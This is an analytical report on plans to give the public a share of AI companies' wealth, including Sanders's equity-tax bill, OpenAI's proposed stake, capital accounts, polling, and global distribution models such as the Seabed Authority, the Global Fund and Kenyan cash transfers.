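| President Trump's "partnership" | The government makes deals with companies | Not settled | The American public, in some form |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Companies pay a 50% tax in new shares | Seven commissioners | Americans, through payments and public services |
| Trump Accounts, which already exist | The Treasury and families put in cash, which buys index funds | The index funds' managers | The children who own the accounts |

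### Donated shares and taxed shares

After OpenAI published its plan in April, industry sources estimated that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). By July, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the government 5% of its shares. Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's stake at about $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation of $852 billion. That is roughly $120 of shares for each American, who would get about $6 a year if the fund paid out 5% annually.

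President Trump had already welcomed the idea of government stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His administration had taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel the year before. Trump also ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that only Congress can create one.

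Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would hand over enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund. That overstates their agreement, since Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* that OpenAI's Altman had told Sanders he couldn't support a 50% stake.

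None of these proposals had produced a fund by the autumn. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. As Anthropic prepared to list its shares, Hornstein expected in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans would benefit from AI long before the proposals took effect. Those pension plans invest for retired teachers, police officers and other public employees, so they give only part of the public a stake.

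### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a year

Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An annual payout of 5% would total $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic would supply only about a sixth of the fund, even at Anthropic's November value of $1.5 trillion. Much of the rest would come from companies that sell chips and computing power. Nvidia alone, worth about $5 trillion, would contribute $2.5 trillion.

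The fund would have trouble turning these shares into cash. Senator Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their market value. Large American companies typically pay closer to 1%.

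| Yearly dividends, as a share of market value | Fund's income | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $35 billion | About $100 |
| 1% | $70 billion | About $200 |
| 5% | $350 billion | About $1,000 |

Selling shares could make up the difference and give the public its $1,000 at first, but it would gradually reduce the public's voting power. Under the bill, no payout may "require" a sale, which seems to leave the commissioners free to choose one, although Roll Call reported that the fund wouldn't be allowed to sell. If dividends came to 1% and the commissioners sold 4% of the fund's shares each year to cover the rest, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 33% in ten years.

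The commissioners could also press companies to pay larger dividends. This might work at Nvidia, which makes large profits. A developer that is still losing money would have to borrow or sell new shares to fund the dividends.

Even the 5% isn't guaranteed, because the bill only authorises Congress to spend that much. Legislators would still have to approve the money, and they could choose health care or housing over direct payments. The same weakness let Alaska's legislators cut their state's dividend.

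If AI companies' share prices halved, the most the fund could pay each American would fall from about $1,000 to $500, and families who had come to rely on the money would bear that loss. The senator's office says that the companies would bear any losses and the government wouldn't. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the office's claim leaves out the loss to these families.

### What new shares do to existing owners

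The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* works through the tax for a company with 100 shares. Because the bill requires newly issued shares, the company has to create another 100 and give them all to the Treasury, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. Someone who owned 10 of the original shares would still have 10, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%.

A company would have to pay this tax again whenever it issued more shares, though the senator calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company has 200 million shares after the tax, half of them in the public fund, and each is worth $100. For every new share it sells, it must give the Treasury another for free, so to raise $1 billion from investors it would have to sell about 10.5 million shares at $95 and give away the same number. The private owners' original 100 million shares would lose $5 each, or $500 million in total.

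Raising money by selling shares would therefore be very expensive for a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power. It would probably borrow more instead, which would make it more likely to fail if AI revenue was lower than expected. The rule also applies to shares that employees receive as pay. Congress could fix much of this by taxing only the shares that exist when a company first qualifies, but the public's stake would then shrink as the company issued more shares.

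The OpenAI Foundation would be one of the largest losers. Its stake would fall from 26% to 13%, and its $140.2 billion of ordinary shares would be worth about $70.1 billion if the tax didn't change the company's total value. The Foundation's rights to further shares could lose more than half their value, because the warrant from the restructuring pays off only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. The bill makes no exception for shares owned by a charity, so it would move money pledged to all of humanity into a fund for Americans.

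The Foundation could also lose control of the company. The bill requires companies to give the Treasury shares of every class in proportion, which would include half of the Class N shares that elect OpenAI's board. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the Foundation's approval before the company creates new voting shares of this kind, but a federal law would almost certainly override it. The Foundation and the commissioners would then each have half the votes for OpenAI's board, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

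The U.S. Senate bill would also require AI companies to separate from other businesses within 90 days. Google, for example, would have to split its AI models from its search engine. The bill would also bar AI companies from sharing directors with organisations that are not AI companies. Most of the Foundation's directors would therefore have to leave one of the two boards they sit on, as critics of the overlap have wanted.

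The same provision bars an AI company from being "held by" an entity engaged in any other business, but doesn't define "held". If owning any shares counts, Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI. The Foundation might have to do the same if a court decided that giving grants was a business. A forced sale of $70 billion of shares in 90 days would bring in much less than their normal price.

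### The state as regulator and owner

Senator Sanders wants the shares partly for the money and partly for the votes, which he says would let the public stop AI projects that harm people. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as they could at each company. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it cost the company money, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

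The government would have a conflict of interest because it would also regulate the companies it half owned. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a safety agency is considering whether to delay a dangerous model by six months, which would reduce the company's value by 10%. With a 5% stake, the public fund would lose $5 billion. With a 50% stake, it would lose $50 billion, or about $145 per American. Voting shares would make it easier for the government to stop the release, but the larger stake would also give it a much larger financial reason to allow it.

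OpenAI's smaller plan has the same problem. Tom's Hardware reported that the US government had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 only days before the news of the 5% offer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government an interest in such decisions, though it called the talks "very preliminary". If only OpenAI contributed shares, officials would also have a reason to treat its models more gently than its rivals'. Equal contributions from every developer would remove that favouritism but leave the government with a reason to go easy on all of them.

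*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want the public to own shares in them, as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The senator's bill partly addresses this problem by forbidding the fund to bail out failing companies. But a later Congress could still rescue them with other money, and might feel more pressure to do so if every American owned a share.

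Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders make a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They expect the managers of a fund that owns half of Nvidia to support chip sales as eagerly as its private investors do. They would rather share the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. They want governments to influence the technology by building AI models that private companies would have to compete with.

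Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They argue that Norway's fund made the country dependent on oil companies and slowed its action on climate change. But most of that dependence comes from taxing oil companies and owning oil fields, so it would exist without the fund. A government that relied on AI taxes would also have a reason to protect AI profits. The conflict of interest is probably worse with shares, because their price falls as soon as investors hear about a new rule, while tax revenue falls later and less visibly.

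The appeal of a public AI model is that a government could set its rules directly. Schneier and his co-author point to Apertus, a Swiss model that researchers trained on public supercomputers using properly licensed data. They acknowledge that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Building a public model that could compete with them would be very expensive, and a weaker one will put little pressure on companies whose customers want the most capable system.

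The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, is more worried about competition. Companies hoping to sell to an AI developer might put more effort into pleasing the White House than into improving their products. Developers might use their connections to win government contracts or to get rules that keep out new competitors. The Forum would leave ownership to private investors and doesn't propose another way to share the gains.

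It also objects to the government having directors at competing companies. American antitrust law generally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, because they could use the position to limit competition. The bill forbids the commissioners to vote their shares in any way that coordinates competitors, but it gives the government's directors at every company the same goals. If the commissioners made every developer delay its next model for safety tests, they would violate the ban on coordination while carrying out their duty under the bill to promote public safety. The bill should explicitly allow the commission to order such tests, because they could be the most valuable thing it does.

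The Hoover Institution essay focuses on the risk of political control over companies. When Congress created Social Security in 1935, officials considered investing its reserves in company shares. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported Social Security, feared that this would give Washington too much power over business, and many supporters of the New Deal shared his worry. Congress restricted the reserves to government debt. The essay presents Canada's pension fund as a better model, but warns that even a fund designed to be passive must decide how to vote its shares.

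The senator's bill tries to limit political influence. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They couldn't own shares in AI companies, and they couldn't work for one until five years after leaving the commission. The commission would have to publish all its votes at least quarterly.

These protections have gaps. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write the lists of candidates, and the president would choose from them. A party that controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress would therefore control the whole selection, although no more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to the same party. Courts also may not enforce the limits on dismissal. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies who had similar protection while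 they challenged their removal in court.

### The case for voting shares

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, answer the critics in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They accept that the fund might receive only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends and that AI shares could collapse, but money is a fairly small part of their case. They argue that public shares would give voters some influence over who sits on OpenAI's board and whether new data centres run on gas or wind, neither of which voters can decide now.

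They also argue that ownership works faster than other tools. A clean-energy program under President Biden took two years to commit its grants, and the next administration cancelled it. By contrast, the Trump administration made US Steel reopen a plant in Illinois within months of gaining partial control of the company.

Wilkins and Tucker admit that the government could misuse its votes. A cautious administration might always side with management, and a corrupt one might use its directors to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulation. They also point to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender that President Hoover set up in 1932 and President Roosevelt later made much more ambitious. A weak fund could improve in the same way, but a later president could also take over a good fund and make it worse.

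The government can get control of a company without owning half of it. In US Steel, for example, it holds a "golden share", a single special share that lets it block certain decisions. Such a share pays almost nothing, so the government would lose little money by using it against the company's interests. Congress could take a golden share in each large AI developer, with a veto over the release of dangerous models, and put ordinary non-voting shares in a separate fund. The officials with the veto would then not be responsible for the fund's value, and the fund's managers would have no power over the companies.

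This would remove much of the conflict between regulating companies and owning shares in them, though the president would still want the fund to do well. It would also leave a president with an easy way to threaten companies. A law that let a safety agency block dangerous releases, subject to court review, would achieve much of the same purpose without any shares.

### Giving each person the shares

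A government could avoid some of these problems by giving the shares to individuals. With universal capital accounts, each person owns an investment account and receives the income from it. Dario Amodei has mentioned these accounts alongside a universal basic income. The usual argument for them is that wealth will go to whoever "owns the robots", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts it, so everyone should be an owner.

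Giving each person an account that holds shares leaves a board with much less to decide. Nobody has to choose recipients, because everyone gets the same amount, and once people can sell their shares, they decide how fast to spend the money. Unlike a foundation's beneficiaries, they can also sue if someone takes their money. Congress would find it harder to take back shares that people already owned than to cut a yearly payment, as Alaska did with its dividend.

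The hardest rule to write is when people may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of owners ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from using the shares to pay for an operation. One compromise would be to let people sell a small part of their shares each year.

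Most of the 345 million owners would ignore the company's meetings, so whoever managed their accounts would probably vote their shares. Accounts are also a poor way to pay for things that nobody can buy alone, such as a vaccine for a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

The United States already has a limited version of public share ownership for children. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Older children can have accounts but don't get the $1,000. The money goes into low-cost funds that track a broad index of American shares, and children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

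| | Universal capital account | Trump Account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets one | Everyone | Children under 18 |
| Who gets public money | Everyone, equally | Children born from 2025 to 2028 |
| What it holds | Whatever the law chooses, such as AI shares | Broad funds of American shares |
| Who can add more | Depends on the design | Families, employers, charities and governments |

Family contributions make Trump Accounts much less equal, even though the Treasury deposits the same $1,000 for each eligible child. Relatives and employers can add up to $5,000 a year for each child. If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a child who gets only the Treasury's $1,000 will have about $2,400 at 18, while one whose parents add $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. An AI account meant to spread wealth should probably keep public gifts separate from family savings.

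Axios reported that AI companies' shares might go into Trump Accounts. The law would have to change first, since the accounts can hold only broad index funds. Companies could instead sell the shares and donate the cash through a charity. The OpenAI Foundation could already do this, because the law lets charities give money to large groups of account holders, such as all children born in a particular year. But it would have to explain how a gift only to American children serves its mission to benefit all of humanity.

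The next table applies each plan to the Foundation's $167 billion. It assumes that the Foundation's rights to further shares lose value at the same rate as its ordinary shares, and that the public funds pay out 5% a year.

| Rule | The Foundation keeps | The American public gets | Each American receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives 5% in new shares | $158.65 billion | $8.35 billion | About $1.20 a year |
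| Sanders's 50% tax | $83.5 billion | $83.5 billion | About $12 a year |
| Equal capital accounts | Nothing | $167 billion | About $480 of shares, once |

The tax would take half the Foundation's wealth, which would give each American about enough to buy a sandwich every year. The tax's main attraction is that it would collect much more from the other owners of AI companies. Congress could exempt the Foundation's shares, or have OpenAI replace the shares the Foundation loses, at little cost to the public fund.

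### What Americans told a pollster

In July 2026, news reports said that 69% of Americans wanted AI companies to give half their stock to the public. The figure comes from a survey that the polling company Verasight ran on 18 and 19 June. Its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked people whether they supported a senator's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public".

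*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the sample as 1,690 adults, but the 69% figure comes from only 849 of them. The other 841 were told that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, and 64% of them supported it. The margin of error for each half of the sample is about four percentage points, so chance could explain some of the difference. Among Republicans, support was 59% when the question didn't name Sanders and 48% when it did, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026).

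The wording probably raised support. Respondents had to support or oppose the plan, even if they were unsure. The question also gave no information about existing shareholders, many of whom are ordinary people with pensions, or about who would vote the stock. Most supporters were lukewarm. In the version without the senator's name, 48% supported the plan "somewhat" and only 21% "strongly".

Verasight also asked the full sample whether the federal government should be able to block the release of an AI system that posed a risk. Support was 81%, higher than for public ownership, and this power wouldn't require the government to own any shares.

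## Distribution to people in every country

Verasight asked only Americans whether they should own half of the AI companies. OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", and about 96% of those people live outside the United States. The public funds under discussion in Washington would pay nothing to people in other countries. The OpenAI Foundation can spend its money anywhere, but its directors choose the recipients and no foreigner has a right to a share.

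A distribution could reasonably favour Americans, because their taxes subsidise the Foundation and the US government already has the means to pay them. But AI will also put people out of work in countries that have no large AI companies. Outsourcing firms in the Philippines employ well over a million people, many of them in call centres. If American AI systems replace these workers, the Philippine government will lose the income tax they paid and have few ways to tax the companies that took the business.

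### Where the OpenAI Foundation spends its money

The 163 groups in the second round of the US-only People-First AI Fund are based in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation. Another American program, which Makanju announced in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, will use AI to help clinics find patients who have dropped out of treatment. It aims to double the rate at which people in four states are cured of hepatitis C.

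The OpenAI Foundation's work abroad includes $60 million for weather and crop disease forecasts. The Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* sets a target of reaching 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years, or 60 cents per farmer. The Foundation is also working with the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) on a $50 million program for cities around the world, with grants of $500,000 to $2 million.

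| Program | Amount | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, both rounds | $100 million | Americans |
| Health care, starting with hepatitis C | $100 million | Americans |
| Weather and crop disease forecasts | $60 million | Farmers in Asia and East Africa |
| Public services in cities, with Rockefeller | $50 million between them | City residents worldwide |
| Open health data | More than $125 million | Anyone who can use the research |

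The two American programs come to about 58 cents for each American. Even if the OpenAI Foundation paid the whole $50 million for cities and all of it went abroad, the next two programs would come to about 1.4 cents for each person elsewhere, roughly one-fortieth as much. These early grants total less than 0.3% of the $167 billion, so the balance could still change a great deal.

The farming program has some good evidence behind it. The Foundation cites randomised trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what they planted and when. National weather agencies would eventually run the service, so it could outlast the grant. But three of the six grants go to American universities, one of them on behalf of another organisation. The farmers also had no vote on whether to receive forecasts or cash.

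Two other projects are easy to confuse with the Foundation's grants. OpenAI, the company, and the Gates Foundation together committed $50 million in funding and technology to 1,000 African clinics and their communities, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation is one of 60 organisations that want AI to work in the languages of 3.4 billion people whom current models serve poorly. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) gives no budget for this and leaves the group's governance to be worked out over the following year.

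### When equal payments make sense

If the Foundation paid out 5% of its $167 billion, it would have $8.35 billion a year to distribute. The last row of the table uses an assumed delivery cost of 15% of the money.

| Who gets the money | How many | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Every American | 345 million people | About $24 a year |
| Everyone in the world | 8.3 billion people | About $1 a year |
| Everyone in extreme poverty | About 800 million people | About $10 a year |
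| A different group of poor households each year | About 7 million households | $1,000 once |

Confirming someone's identity and sending them money could easily cost more than $1. The fund in Senator Sanders's bill would allow a larger payment, because the $350 billion that would pay each American $1,000 would give everyone in the world about $42. In California $42 is very little, but it is about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

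If everyone receives the same payment, nobody has to prove that they are poor, officials have fewer chances to favour their friends, and people who would never qualify for aid have a reason to defend the fund. But paying everyone in the world $3 a day would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 8% of world output. A fund that paid out 5% of its assets a year would need $180 trillion to cover this.

When money is limited, a distributor can do more good by giving it to poorer people than by dividing it among everyone. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income. On that assumption, a dollar is worth 60 times as much to someone with $1,000 a year as to someone with $60,000.

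Public goods can do better still, because many people can use them at once. The Foundation's health data program costs about 1.5 cents per person in the world, too little to buy anyone a better medicine if the money were divided equally. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable datasets are never created because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. But a discovery still has to reach patients. A cure for hepatitis C has existed for more than a decade, yet Makanju notes that two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated.

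### The Windfall Trust's global dividend

The Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share AI wealth, has explored a way to pay people everywhere. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes a fund that would hold AI wealth for humanity and make regular payments to individuals. She regards the payments as people's rightful share of wealth built on common knowledge, not as charity. One suggestion is to give AI companies broad exemptions from copyright law in exchange for a living income for the public. Novelists might reasonably object that they would give up their copyright while everyone shared the payment.

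The essay considers four ways to raise the money and is frank about their problems.

| Source of money | Main problem |
|---|---|
| A stronger version of the Windfall Clause | Companies can hide, move or reinvest their profits |
| Shares in AI companies and their suppliers | Nobody knows which companies will end up with the gains |
| Fees from companies that replace many workers with AI | AI developers would all have to insist on the fee |
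| Taxes on AI profits or productivity | Governments would have to send some of the revenue abroad |

The fee is the most unusual idea. A bank that replaced thousands of clerks would have to pay into the fund to keep its access to advanced AI. The fee would work only until one developer offered the bank a similar system without it.

Yelizarova wants people to have a legal claim to their payments, because Alaska's legislators could cut a dividend to which residents had no such claim. The model is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina that pays members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from its casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up. But the tribe has a membership roll, a government and courts, while a farmer in Malawi whose global dividend stopped would have no obvious court in which to sue.

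Payments would start in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew, which fits the arithmetic above. The essay leaves open who would appoint the fund's managers, who could dismiss them, and which country's law would apply. It suggests that a crisis might force governments to agree, as 44 countries did at Bretton Woods in 1944 when they designed the IMF and the World Bank. The precedent is slightly worrying because the countries that contributed the most money to those institutions also got the most votes.

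### Sharing the seabed

Governments have already promised to share one resource, the seabed beyond national waters, with everyone. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating it as the "common heritage of humankind", according to the United Nations' *Mineral resources*. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the principle and created the International Seabed Authority, which must share the financial benefits of mining fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

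Each member country has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, but most important decisions start in a Council of 36. Three of the Council's four voting groups have four members each and represent large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters. The fourth contains the developing countries among the remaining members. If the Council can't reach consensus, most decisions need a two-thirds majority and fail if most members of any group object. Three large investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

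The rules for sharing money are even harder to pass because the Council must adopt them by consensus. A 15-member Finance Committee that advises on them also works by consensus.

The International Seabed Authority (2023) describes how the committee used standard measures of inequality and global welfare to compare three formulas. Members could look up their country's share under each formula in an online model, which must have made agreement harder. The choice of formula can matter more than the size of the fund. If the OpenAI Foundation divided its $8.35 billion equally among the UN's 193 member states, each would get about $43 million, or $4,300 per person in Nauru and 3 cents per person in India.

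The committee released its first draft framework only in 2024, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. Its members have been discussing a Common Heritage Fund, which could pay for shared projects and so avoid some of the argument over each country's share. There may be little money to share, because mining revenue would first cover the Authority's own costs and compensate developing countries whose mines lost business. An analysis commissioned by Greenpeace of six mines opening in the early 2030s found that the returns would make almost no difference to national accounts. Greenpeace opposes seabed mining, but officials also expect little revenue in the early years.

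The International Seabed Authority's 2026 session ended without agreed rules for mining, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), so the Authority still has no mining revenue to share. It is also short of money for smaller purposes. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) shows that a fund to help members from developing countries attend meetings, including the Finance Committee's own, was overdrawn by $115,418.

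A global body for AI wealth could easily get stuck in the same way if every government could veto the formula. The OpenAI Foundation has an advantage because its board could adopt a formula next week without asking any government.

### The Global Fund's two voting groups

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began in 2002, has been far more successful at distributing money. Its board has 20 voting members, ten for donors and ten for recipients. Governments hold eight of the donor seats, and companies and private foundations hold one each. Developing countries hold seven of the recipient seats, and charities and people affected by the diseases hold the other three.

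The board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each group, so four of the ten recipient members can stop a plan that every donor supports. No single country can stop a plan, unlike at the Seabed Authority, where one country could block a decision on sharing money.

The Fund also separates the jobs that the OpenAI Foundation's directors combine. In each country, a committee of officials, charities and patients writes the funding request. Independent experts review it before the board approves the grant, and outside firms check the spending.

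The Global Fund estimates that the programs it supports had saved 70 million lives by the end of 2024. In the countries where it invests, the combined death rate from AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria had fallen by 63% since 2002. The estimate of lives saved comes from models of what would have happened without treatment and prevention, and part of the credit belongs to other donors and the countries' own health budgets. Even if the Fund were responsible for only a tenth of those lives, few institutions would have saved as many.

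The Global Fund's main weakness is that it has to ask donors for more money every three years. It sought $18 billion in 2025 and had pledges of $11.34 billion after its November summit. Earlier that year, it had cut $1.43 billion from grants that countries were already counting on. Donors can also suspend payments after a scandal. Several did so in 2011 after reports of fraud, although the Fund was trying to recover only about $34 million of the $13 billion it had spent.

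The OpenAI Foundation could solve the money problem. At 5% a year, it could give $25 billion over three years, more than twice what all the donors pledged. But its directors would probably refuse, because private foundations share a single seat, and the foundation would have at most one vote in 20 while providing about two-thirds of the money. They might accept a new fund that copied the two voting groups, perhaps with some recipient seats for people chosen by lot, as in Austria's council.

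### What happened when Kenyan villages received cash

A distributor can also bypass most of these institutions by sending money directly to poor people. The economists Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues tested this in western Kenya, in a trial published in 2022. They randomly chose about half of 653 villages. In the chosen villages, GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 by mobile phone to each household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty. More than 10,500 households received the money.

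The researchers also gave cash to two-thirds of the villages in some areas and one-third in others. They could then see whether a large inflow of money raised prices or hurt neighbours who got nothing.

About a year and a half later, the households that got the money were spending roughly 12% more than similar households in the other villages. Their neighbours' spending was up by about the same percentage, because much of the cash had gone to local businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. Each dollar increased the local economy by an estimated $2.50.

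Several of the same economists later found that the cash also reduced infant deaths by nearly half. Women were more likely to give birth in hospital and worked less in late pregnancy. This may be the strongest argument for cash, since GiveDirectly hadn't told anyone to spend the money on health.

The trial is less informative about a global dividend. Its payments were large, one-time sums, while a dividend of $1 a year wouldn't let a pregnant woman stop working. People also spent the payments in a region where businesses could easily serve more customers. If every region received money at once, some of the extra demand would probably raise prices.

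At $1,000 per household, the Foundation could reach about 7 million households a year. If the world's 800 million poorest people live in households of five, reaching each household once would take about 22 years.

### Obstacles to paying people directly

Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of them are among the poorest. A fund that required documents would miss them, but without documents it could pay the same person several times. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to prove that each is a different person. Its founders suggested that the system could one day help distribute a basic income funded by AI. Kenya suspended the scans in 2023 over privacy concerns, and a court later ordered the company to delete the data it had collected there.

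In the Kenyan villages, field workers visited people's homes instead. This is slower but doesn't require a global database. It also depends on honest staff, and in 2022 GiveDirectly lost about $900,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo to a fraud involving its own workers.

Governments can be a bigger obstacle to these payments than thieves. A ruler who stays in power by controlling food and jobs won't want foreigners paying his opponents, and North Korea is unlikely to allow any payments. A distributor could save the money for people it can't reach, but they might wait decades for it. It could also help refugees from those countries, who are often easier to find.

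A government that allows the payments can still take much of the money through its official exchange rate. Suppose a dollar is worth 200 pesos in the market, but the law requires a charity to exchange it at the central bank for 100. A family whose dividend is $10 will receive 1,000 pesos instead of 2,000, and the state will keep the difference. Researchers estimated in 2021 that the Syrian government had captured about half of each aid dollar exchanged this way. Mobile payments in dollars would avoid the loss, but a government that profits from the official rate can prohibit them.

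The last obstacle is the developer's own government, which can claim the wealth before it leaves the country, as Senator Sanders's bill would. Seabed mining faces a similar obstacle. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and the Trump administration has begun a process to authorise mining in international waters on its own, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A company that mines under an American permit could leave the Authority with nothing to collect.

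The Foundation's best protection is to sell shares and distribute the money early, since Congress can't easily take back cash that a family in Kenya has already spent. It could also give some of the proceeds to independent funds in several countries. A treaty would protect the money for longer, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, and the Senate still hasn't approved the Law of the Sea Convention, which it received in 1994.
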